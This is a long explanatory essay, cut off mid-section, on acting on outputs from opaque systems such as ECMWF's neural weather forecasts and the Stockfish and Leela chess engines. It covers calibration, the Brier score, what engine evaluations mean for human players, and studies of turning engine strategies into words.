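# Using AI outputs when the reasoning behind them cannot be inspected

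## What it means to use an output without seeing the reasoning

People often act on a machine's output without being able to follow how the machine produced it. A commuter who knows nothing about meteorology takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and nobody thinks this reckless. Chess players, traders, doctors, lenders and mathematicians now do something similar with moves, trades, risk scores and proofs, though the practice is far more disputed in some of these fields. An output is whatever a system gives its user. The system's internal reasoning is the computation that leads from input to output, whether or not anyone can read it, and a system is opaque when its user cannot follow that reasoning.

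Forecasters have recently moved closer to the commuter's position. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs a neural network alongside its physics-based simulation of the atmosphere. The network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters fitted to data rather than on rules somebody wrote. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes a network with 229 million parameters, trained on weather records going back to 1979. It produces 51 forecasts at a time, varied by random noise, and the share that show rain gives a chance of rain. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the network beats the physics-based system on most scores. No meteorologist can go through the 229 million parameters and say what each contributes to a given forecast.

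### What "interpretable" can mean

A common response to such systems is to ask that they be interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers used the word without defining it and meant different things by it. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. For someone who has to use an output, the word conflates three abilities, each of which a person can have without the others: following the internal reasoning, understanding what the output means, and knowing what to do with it.

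Lipton calls a model transparent when a person can follow its internal reasoning, and he describes three kinds of transparency. In the strictest kind, a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. A looser kind requires only that each part have a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "blood pressure over 150". The third kind is an understanding of the training procedure, such as a proof that it always settles on a single solution. Size matters as much as the type of model, and Lipton points out that a formula with many inputs can be harder to understand than a small neural network. He also remarks that people are not transparent in any of these ways.

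Understanding what an output means is a separate matter, and people easily get it wrong, as rain forecasts show. In *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, Marsh (2007) explains that a 30% chance of rain in a US National Weather Service forecast means a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a particular point during a stated period, typically twelve hours. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what they took such a forecast to mean. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' interpretation, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. The most common interpretation in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and several people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten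 meteorologists expected rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have them, but many of the patients thought he meant 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The confusion arose because he hadn't stated the reference class, the set of cases the percentage applies to, and a full account of the drug's chemistry would not have cleared it up.

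People can misread a forecast and still act sensibly on it. The same survey asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who read the forecast correctly, 53.5% among those who thought the percentage referred to time, and 50.6% among those who thought it referred to area. These differences are small, so the misunderstanding hardly matters for umbrellas. It would matter to a builder deciding whether to pour concrete, because someone who thinks the percentage refers to time will believe that rain is certain and only its duration is unknown. Even a meteorologist who understands the forecast perfectly cannot tell a stranger whether to move a wedding indoors, because that depends on how bad a wet wedding would be. From here on, "interpretation" means the human work of deciding what an output means, whether it applies to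 the case at hand and what to do about it.

### Where opacity comes from

Some systems are opaque only because somebody keeps them secret, and disclosure would remove the opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this shallow opacity. For example, a bank could find out why its system turned down an applicant but does not tell. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, is a well-known case. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, class it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

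Disclosing how a model is built does not make it less complex. ECMWF builds its network from open-source components so that outsiders can run it, but running it does not help them follow its internal reasoning. The parameters they can inspect don't correspond to anything a meteorologist has a name for. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle, given enough time and skill, from those that nobody can understand. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, so even a system in the first group may be replaced before anyone could finish reviewing it.

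A computation can also be too long to check, even when every step is elementary. The standard example is Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Part of the proof showed that more than a thousand configurations each have a certain property, and only a computer could check them all. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration, with a computer's help. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests that the same reply could be made about computer simulations.

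Most philosophers start from a definition that covers all of these cases. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not then know all the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the system. For example, a secret credit formula is opaque to the applicant but not to the lender. Humphreys argues that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice, and this applies to the old physics-based weather models as well as to the new networks.

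Beisbart points out that Humphreys's definition does not settle which elements are relevant. If they are large chunks, such as the computed state of the atmosphere at noon, a scientist can inspect them and the simulation is no longer opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful in practice, though Humphreys's has the advantage that anyone applying it must ask who lacks knowledge, and of what.

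### Reliability and calibration

If the commuter cannot inspect the reasoning, the obvious substitute is the system's record. Reliability is how often a system's outputs are right under stated conditions, so a record may not hold when those conditions change. For example, ECMWF's network takes its starting data from the physics-based system. When the centre prepared a new version of that system, the existing network performed worse on the new data, so its earlier record was not a good guide to how it would perform after the change. ECMWF therefore retrained the network and introduced both new versions on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

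One day's weather cannot show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right. Forecasts can instead be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. (Meteorologists call this property "reliability", a word that other fields use differently.) The check needs many cases, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% on ten independent days will see exactly seven wet ones only about 27% of the time.

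Calibration is also not enough. Suppose rain falls on five days out of ten. Forecaster A gives 50% every day. Forecaster B gives 80% on five of the days, four of which are wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which is wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B tells people more. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, captures the difference. It is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better.

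| Forecaster | Stated chance | Days | Wet days | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 |
| B | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| B | 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

A scores 2.50 / 10 = 0.25 and B scores 1.60 / 10 = 0.16. The difference matters to a pedestrian who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance is 56% or more, roughly the average threshold that Gigerenzer and colleagues found among people who read the forecast correctly. This person never takes an umbrella when relying on A and gets wet five times, but with B gets wet once and carries the umbrella unnecessarily once.

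Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as B does but announces 100% and 0% in place of 80% and 20%. C is badly wrong on two of the ten days and scores 2 / 10 = 0.20, which is better than A and worse than B. C has the same information as B but scores worse because of overconfidence. The umbrella-carrier would make the same decisions with either forecast, since C's numbers fall on the same sides of 56% as B's. Someone who must act at a 10% risk would wrongly do nothing on C's "0%" days, when it rains one time in five.

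The score also gives a forecaster no reason to misstate the probability. If the real chance of rain is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Scores with this property are called proper, and they are now used for training as well as evaluation. Lang and Magnusson trained the first operational version of ECMWF's network on a relative of the Brier score that handles quantities such as millimetres of rain. Earlier networks were trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which made their maps too smooth and the members of an ensemble too alike, so the resulting probabilities did not match what happened.

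### Is a good record enough?

One of two recurring views about opaque systems is that a good record is enough to justify using them. The philosophers Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains it, researchers may believe the results of a computational method because it yields trustworthy results most of the time, and they need not know why it does. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm, such as from tests or the competence of the people who built it. Doboszewski and Elder hold a conditional form of the view, arguing that astronomers may use opaque machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Alex John London defends opaque medical AI on similar grounds.

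The opposing view accepts that records matter but holds that some uses also require reasons. Müller writes that a person who asks why their credit application failed wants a justification in terms of reasons, not only a causal account. A justification here means grounds for accepting or acting on an output, which need not describe how the system produced it. An explanation answers a why-question, and a single forecast can raise several: why it will rain, why the network gave 70%, and why one should take an umbrella. Lipton adds that reasons given to people who want to contest a decision must be open to refutation, with some way to change the decision if those reasons are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a different argument for the view to Ramón Alvarado: users of an instrument need to know how it fails, which they cannot learn from a success rate.

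### Questions for each case

Which view fits depends a good deal on the case, and four questions help sort the cases. The simplest is what kind of output the system produces. A chess engine gives a move and a number, a lender's model gives a score, and a proof checker gives a verdict on whether each step follows. People tend to make mistakes when they treat one kind of output as another.

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check because the outcome is known within days. The National Weather Service, which now has its own AI models, maintains public websites that plot their performance against observations. Such comparisons reveal specific faults as well as average performance. Lang and Magnusson report that ECMWF's network produced traces of rain in deserts where none fell, and that it underestimated the extreme rainfall of Storm Hans in the Alps in April 2025 by more than the physics-based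 system did. A trader or a doctor may wait much longer to learn whether an output was right, or may never find out clearly.

Outputs vary just as much in what they leave a person to interpret. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The system's error rate, however low, could not have settled whether this particular flag was correct. If the same system controlled a weapon, there might have been nobody in a position to check the footage.

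A calibrated 70% chance of rain lets the commuter, the builder and the wedding planner each apply their own threshold, which a bare "rain" would not. None of them learns from it why rain is likely, and theories of statistical explanation differ on whether such a number can count as an explanation.

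## What a chess engine's evaluation tells a player

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move and an evaluation, a number that rates the position for one side. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) are two of the strongest. Both are open source, but a player still cannot follow their reasoning, because there is far too much of it and a good part runs through a neural network. The player can find out what the evaluation measures. Stockfish's evaluation now represents a frequency, like the percentage in a rain forecast, but players can easily be mistaken about whose games the frequency comes from.

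### How Stockfish reaches a move and a number

Stockfish searches ahead through the legal moves, the opponent's replies, and the replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of these lines. It works backwards from those scores, assuming each side picks its best move, a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's two replies lead to positions with scores of +0.8 and −0.5 for White. After the second, they lead to +0.2 and +0.3. Black would answer the first move with the reply worth −0.5 and the second with the reply worth +0.2, so White should play the second move, and the position is worth +0.2.

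The program can skip some of this work without changing the answer. If it already has +0.2 for the second move and then finds the −0.5 reply to the first, it can drop the first move without checking Black's other reply, because that reply could not raise the move's value above −0.5. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

Other shortcuts can change the engine's evaluation. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, the engine searches one half-move deeper at a time, and a complete search could not get past a depth of eight or ten because most positions offer 20 to 40 moves. Stockfish therefore discards moves that score badly on rough tests, searches other doubtful moves to a reduced depth, and extends the search for important ones such as checks. At depth 50, version 15.1 followed an average of only about 1.5 moves per half-move. As a result, Stockfish overlooks some short checkmates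 until its search is very deep, although a complete search would find them at a much lower depth.

The neural network scores the positions at the ends of the lines. Until 2020 Stockfish did this with a formula that experts had built by hand from chess concepts. Goucher, in *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, describes an early version of the network that replaced it. Its input records where every piece stands in relation to each king, and its output is a single number. The first layer has more than ten million parameters, but an ordinary move changes only two or three entries of the input, so the program can adjust its previous sums instead of starting again. The input omits some facts about a position, such as whether a king may still castle. Goucher considers this harmless because the deep search decides the move and the network supplies only a quick approximation at the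 end of each line.

According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the engine can search more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. A person checking one position every second, without sleeping, would need almost 16 years to check one second of that search.

### How Leela reaches a move and a number

Leela has a larger network than Stockfish and searches far fewer positions. Goucher puts its speed at 40,000 positions per second, against 50 million for the Stockfish of the time. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that Leela's design follows AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. For any position, Leela's network outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It also outputs a probability for each legal move, and these probabilities guide the search.

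The search builds up a tree of positions one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. At each fork, the visit takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

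U = c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant. For example, suppose c is 2 and the position has had 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.10, so its bonus is 2 × 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.16 and its total is 0.26. Move B has P = 0.1, 5 visits and an average of 0.05, so its bonus is 2 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.33 and its total is 0.38. The search visits B next, although A has the higher average. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits. Its evaluation is an average over many lines, whereas Stockfish's comes from the end of the single best line it has found.

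The search needs one number per position, and the simplest way to get it is to subtract the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, but this loses information. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* gives a sample output with a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The difference is 0.114, and the expected score (the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw) is 55.7%. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss would have the same difference and expected score. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would much prefer the second position, but can tell the two apart only by seeing all three chances.

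Stockfish and Leela are less independent than their designs suggest. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Agreement between the two engines about a position is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated programs would be.

### What +1.00 means

Engines have traditionally given evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Scores from Stockfish's network depend much less on counting pieces, so they became less closely tied to the value of a pawn, and the meaning of the unit began to change. A programmer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a page from a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, gives the evaluation Stockfish needed to win half its games against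 itself. This figure rose from 1.13 in June 2020 to 1.34 in April 2022 and 1.67 in July 2022, so a player who compared evaluations from different versions was comparing different units.

The developers then fixed the unit by definition. Since version 15.1, as the Stockfish release notes explain, +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. This is a large advantage, because nearly all of the other 50% are draws. The chance of winning follows a standard S-shaped curve:

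win chance = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v) / b))

The search produces the internal score v. The constant a is the internal score at which the engine wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the chance of a win rises around that point. The same formula with −v in place of v gives the chance of a loss, and draws make up the rest. Stockfish divides v by a to get the evaluation on the screen.

Both constants vary with the material left on the board. The *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, for a total of 78 across both sides at the start of a game. At the reference count of 58, the values since September 2026 are a ≈ 304 and b ≈ 61. At 0.00, each side then has about a 0.7% chance of winning, and 98.7% of games are draws. At +0.50, v = 152 and the win chance is only about 7.5%, much less than half the chance at +1.00. It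 rises to 92.5% at +1.50. With every piece on the board, the same fit gives about 96% draws at 0.00, so a level opening is slightly more likely to produce a winner than a level endgame.

These constants come from game results. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) documents the September update, for which the developers used 109 million positions from about two million games between recent versions of Stockfish. They compared each position's internal score with the result of its game and fitted the curve to the outcomes, which in effect calibrated the engine's win chances.

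The constant a fell from 385 to 304. The previous update, in January, had only raised it from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). Stockfish had changed between the two updates, probably because of the new network, and an internal score of 304 was now enough to win half the games. With the old constant, Stockfish displayed such a position as 304 / 385, or about +0.79 (roughly 0.78 in the programmer's note). After the update, it displays the same position as +1.00.

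Someone who analysed the same game with Stockfish test versions from late August and early September would have seen the displayed advantages grow by more than a quarter. The update did not change any moves, because Stockfish chooses moves by comparing internal scores and converts those scores to centipawns only for display.

### Whose games the number describes

Stockfish's 50% is a frequency in games between two copies of Stockfish, each with one minute for the whole game and an extra 0.6 seconds per move. The developers warn that the chances are different at other speeds and against other opponents. Human players need a different curve, and the free chess site Lichess provides one:

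Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Despite the name, this is best read as an expected score, because it gives each side 50% at 0.00 and doesn't count draws separately. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the programmer who fitted the constant, explains where it comes from. The programmer started with the more than 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had a reasonable amount of time. The programmer also removed games that ended on the clock or in a quick draw or loss, which left 75,000 data points. Most Lichess users are rated far below 2300, so even this curve probably overstates how well most of them would convert an advantage.

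The curve was not optimistic enough for the blogger jk_182, who wanted to analyse grandmaster games. For *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, jk_182 took about 4,500 games at slow time controls and kept only those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. jk_182 then fitted a curve of the same form to the remaining games and got a constant of 0.007545, roughly twice as large. The new curve overestimates the expected score from about +3.00 upwards, jk_182 adds, since even grandmasters spoil some winning positions.

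| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself: win | Stockfish against itself: draw | Stockfish against itself: expected score | Lichess players rated 2300+: expected score | Grandmasters: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 59% | 68% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 96% | 63% | 76% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | nearly 100% | 68% | 82% |

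With an evaluation of +1.00, Stockfish can expect 75% of the points against itself. Strong Lichess players can expect 59% against each other at the same evaluation, and they need about +3.00 to reach 75%. At +0.50, however, grandmasters score better than Stockfish, presumably because their opponents sometimes make mistakes in slightly worse positions that an engine would hold.

The human columns are approximate because the unit of evaluation has changed since the Lichess fit. In the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, one user explains the large difference between the two curves by saying that the centipawns are the same and only the players differ. That is true within any one version of Stockfish, but in the spring and summer of 2022 Stockfish would have rated a position it now rates +1.00 at between +1.34 and +1.67. If the Lichess sample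 used that older scale, its players scored about 62–65% from such positions. This is still well below 75%, so most of the gap comes from the players.

Leela estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and here too a player needs to know whose games the estimates describe. Lc0's article discusses a game from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, which Leela played against Stockfish in 2020. Stockfish gave 0.00 for every move from move 22 onwards. Leela put the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50 and gave both sides real chances of winning. In another game from the same match, Leela evaluated the position as a dead draw from early on. Both games ended in draws, but the positions were very different for a spectator or a player choosing an opening, and an evaluation of 0.00 does not distinguish them.

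One drawn game cannot show which engine's evaluation was better. The draw fits Stockfish's 0.00 and is not very surprising on Leela's figures either. Other evidence suggests that Leela's figures overstated the winning chances for a match between top engines. In a post about version 0.30, the Lc0 developers reported that their strong networks gave about a 58% chance of a draw from the starting position. Stockfish's developers put the draw rate from that position at close to 100% for top engines of similar strength. Leela's network had learned its chances from its own training games, into which the developers had deliberately introduced blunders that they later had to correct for. Version 0.30 lets users enter the two players' ratings and adjusts the chances of a win, draw and loss accordingly. It does not weaken the search, so the evaluation can still depend on a combination that neither player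 would find.

### Level positions that are not level for people

A more direct test is to take positions an engine rates as level and see how people do in them. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, did this with 26.4 million Lichess games from October 2025. Park selected common opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 0.10 of zero at a depth of 28 half-moves, and required the evaluation to stay reasonably stable as the search deepened. This left 1,661 positions, which players had reached 16.1 million times.

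Raw results from these positions would be misleading because the stronger players may prefer one side. Park therefore predicted each game's result from the players' ratings and the time control, and defined a position's skew as the average gap between White's actual score and the prediction. The median skew was about two percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others. By Park's conversion, that is worth slightly less than 20 rating points.

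Chance alone could produce skews of this size, so Park checked whether they would repeat. Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups, kept only games between members of the same group, and measured every skew once in each group. Positions were compared only with others from the same family of openings, so that an opening's general tendency to favour White could not produce a match. The slope relating one group's skews to the other's was 0.69, meaning that a position ten points better for White than its family's average in the first group was on average 6.9 points better in the second. Chance would give a slope of about zero, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the second group's results within each family gave a slope as high as 0.69.

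Measurement error pulls such a slope below one. Among the 150 most popular positions, where the error is smallest, the slope rose to 0.94. Park also repeated the analysis on games from June 2026 and found a slope of 0.90 between the two months. The skews are therefore real, though mostly small. In 71 positions, the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups. Some of these positions were sharp gambits, but they also included quiet positions with no apparent tactics and skews of eight to eleven points.

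For Stockfish's own games, its formula predicts a draw roughly 96% of the time from a full-board position within 0.10 of zero. In Park's data, which came from amateurs mostly playing blitz, the share of draws was between 3.8% and 5.5%, depending on the players' ratings. An evaluation of 0.00 is therefore a sound forecast of a draw between engines but a very poor one between these amateurs.

The cause of the skews is less clear, since the study is observational and people choose their openings. One side of a position may be harder to play, or the players who enter it on the other side may have studied it at home. Park's data on thinking time fit both explanations. In the positions with the larger skews, the player on the worse-scoring side took 4.2 seconds over the next move and the player on the better-scoring side took 2.5 seconds, against 3.2 seconds in similar positions with little skew.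 The slower moves suggest difficulty, but the unusually fast ones suggest preparation. If the position itself is the cause, switching to the better-scoring side should help any player, but if preparation is the cause, switching will help only those who study. Park plans an experiment that assigns people to sides at random.

### Being sure of the result but not of the moves

None of this makes it unreasonable to trust Stockfish's choice of move. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, examines how a person can have well-founded confidence in a player whose moves they cannot predict. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man. He concludes that his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about the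 result rather than the moves. He thinks Kasparov is more likely to win, and a loss would be evidence against his belief.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident of that, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city. He does not need to know the route, or even where it starts.

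Readers objected that this is less remarkable than it sounds. One, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that people can predict that a long series of coin tosses will come out close to half heads without being able to predict any single toss, and coins are not intelligent. Another reader had already answered a similar objection about pinball, arguing that the ball's final position follows from the chances at each bumper, regardless of where it is supposed to end up, whereas predicting Kasparov's result requires knowing that he is trying to win. Someone with complete move probabilities for both players could simulate the game without knowing this, but nobody has those probabilities.

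A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. One can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat corrects any departure from its setting. On this view Yudkowsky's examples are not mysterious, and the reason to expect Kasparov to win is his record. This seems right, and it brings the argument close to computational reliabilism. Yudkowsky's account also requires the user to know the system's goal, since a record of success at one goal is no reason to expect success at another.

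Chess engines meet both conditions unusually well. The rules are fixed and complete, so the positions Stockfish searches are exactly the ones that can arise on the board, and no outside event can interfere, whereas a weather model can only approximate the atmosphere. The rules also define the goal, so when the developers count wins, draws and losses, they directly measure what they want the engine to achieve.

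Scored games are also easy to produce in huge numbers. When the developers added the neural network in 2020, they did not have to explain what its parameters meant. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 fast games against the handwritten formula, in which the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, and a second match of 40,000 longer games with a similar result. The version with the September 2026 recalibration played 500 games against Stockfish 15, winning 223, losing 43 and drawing 234. Given that result, even someone who could not predict any of the moves could safely expect the newer version to win another 500-game match.

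Records like these also expose particular weaknesses. Stockfish used to have a second, smaller network, which the developers removed in version 19 because it did worse in some positions. The engine makes errors, as the overlooked checkmates show, but those errors lose it games, and its developers have a strong incentive and the means to find them.

The record covers games that the engine plays from start to finish, but most players take one recommended move, or memorise the first dozen moves of an opening, and then continue on their own. Their goal may also differ. A player who must win the last round has no use for a move that leads to a certain draw, even if it has the best evaluation. In Yudkowsky's example the friend drives all the way to the airport, but a player with one engine move is more like a visitor who gets directions for only the first turn. That turn may be the quickest for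 somebody who knows the side streets but a bad choice for somebody who does not.

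## Explaining engine moves to human players

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, said in 2026 that people could still disagree with chess engines, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), a paper on putting engines' plans into words, quotes the remark. A grandmaster may feel that an engine's move is wrong but be unable to give a reason that would survive the engine's analysis.

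In the parts of the interview that Lichess published, Anand estimated that a player who simply follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" there. Such a player has the best idea but probably lacks many of the details.

### When a move is not enough

A player who can consult an engine at every turn needs only its moves. Tournament players cannot use an engine during a game, so they prepare with one at home and play from memory. This works until the opponent plays a move they have not studied.

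Cui and colleagues distinguish a move, which is a decision in one position, from a complete strategy, which gives a move for every position that could arise. A typical chess position offers about 35 replies, so a player preparing an answer to every possible sequence of three replies would need almost 43,000 answers. Since nobody can memorise that many, a player has to know the purpose of the prepared moves to work out the rest at the board.

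Advice can also look sound when the opponent plays as expected but fail when they play differently. Cui and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses. Crosses moves second and follows a list of priorities: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. This gets a draw against an opponent who starts in the centre. If the opponent starts in a corner instead, crosses takes the centre and noughts takes the opposite corner. Crosses has nothing to block, so it follows the list and takes a third corner. Noughts must then block in the last corner, which creates two threats at once, and crosses loses. Someone who tested the list only against the centre opening would think it reliable.

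A pupil will probably never see the same position twice, so a coach needs ideas that apply to other positions, and a list of correct replies to a single position is of little use.

### Move 37

The best-known machine move that experts could not explain comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, describes the 37th move of the second game in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

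Google wrote after the match that the move had a one-in-10,000 chance of being played by a human. This often-repeated figure estimates how likely a person was to choose the move, not how likely the move was to succeed. Google DeepMind's current page, *AlphaGo*, says only that the move had this chance of "being used", which makes the figure easier to misread. AlphaGo had one neural network that selected moves, after learning from expert games, and a separate one that predicted the winner.

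Google gave Lee's 78th move in the fourth game the same one-in-10,000 chance of being played, and the move helped him to his only win of the match. The number is therefore a poor guide to whether a move is good or came from a machine. A spectator who hears such a figure learns that the move is surprising, but still has to find out whether it is good and why.

### Putting a strategy into words

Cui and colleagues tried to give players a written strategy that would still help when the opponent left the main line. They took 100 puzzles from Lichess and used Stockfish to build a small tree of moves for each. Each tree contained the best move on the solver's turns and the three best replies on the opponent's turns. A language model then described the tree in a few sentences.

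The researchers judged a description by how well a solver could play using it. At each of the opponent's turns, the solver had to answer up to three replies, and play continued from whichever answer turned out worst. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and they converted the evaluation into an expected score with Lichess's curve. The first solvers were two OpenAI language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

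| Help given to the solver | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 19.5% |
| Names of the concepts involved | 61.1% | 32.0% |
| Strategy described by o3 | 81.3% | 58.0% |
| The tree of moves itself | 85.1% | 60.2% |
| Stockfish plays instead of the solver | 87.7% | 87.7% |

The descriptions recovered most of the benefit of the tree but usually lost some detail. For longer puzzles, the language models sometimes left out whole branches. When o3 criticised and rewrote its own descriptions, its score as a solver rose to 85.1%, the same as with the tree. The same procedure made gpt-oss-120b's descriptions longer and often wrong, and o3's score with them fell from 79.5% to 67.8%.

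Concept names such as "fork" or "king safety" did not help o3 and helped the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, only somewhat. Given a name, the solver still has to work out which piece should fork which others. In one puzzle, both models were given only the names to turn into advice, and both recommended captures with Black's queen, although the only legal capture was with the king. When o3's expanded descriptions did help gpt-oss-120b, it was partly because o3 had added concrete moves of its own.

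The researchers then recruited 30 university students, most of them with chess.com ratings between beginner level and 2000. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the solution from a children's book of chess tactics, and ten with a description by o3. The researchers rotated the groups of puzzles among the students so that every puzzle appeared under all three conditions.

| Help given to the students | Opponent plays only the engine's best reply | Opponent may try up to three replies |
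|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Solution from the book | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Description by o3 | 60.4% | 51.3% |
| Perfect play | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Both o3's text and the book clearly helped students. They did slightly better with o3's text when the opponent followed the main line, and slightly better with the book when the opponent could deviate from that line. These differences of two or three percentage points are small compared with the standard deviation of students' scores, about 12 to 13 points, so they are only weak evidence that the book's author explained the ideas better.

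The texts suggest why that might be so. For one puzzle, the book explains in one sentence that White gives up the queen temporarily and regains it with a knight fork. o3's description lists three possible replies and what to play against each, and it mistakenly calls a black knight a pawn. If the opponent plays a reply that isn't on the list, the list doesn't help, but a student who understands the fork can still look for it.

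When o3 solved the puzzles itself, it scored higher with its own descriptions than with the book's in both conditions. A developer who tested the descriptions on a language model instead of students would therefore have chosen the wrong text for the harder condition. The study shows that people can follow such a text, but the students had it on the screen throughout each puzzle, so it didn't test whether they could remember it the next day, as a tournament player would have to.

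### Ideas that apply to other positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) measured whether the idea in an explanation still holds in positions the explainer has not seen, which is what a coach would care about. They chose 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and another plausible move lost it. The question to be explained is therefore why the first move is better than the second.

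For each position, the researchers used Stockfish to play on after a good move and after a weaker one, and collected boards from the continuations. A language model saw four boards that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one. It had to propose a property, written as a short program, that was true of the first group and false of the second. The researchers then tested the property on 24 new boards: eight that followed the good move, eight that followed the weaker one, and eight from continuations where the player made the good move but later lost the advantage with a weaker move.

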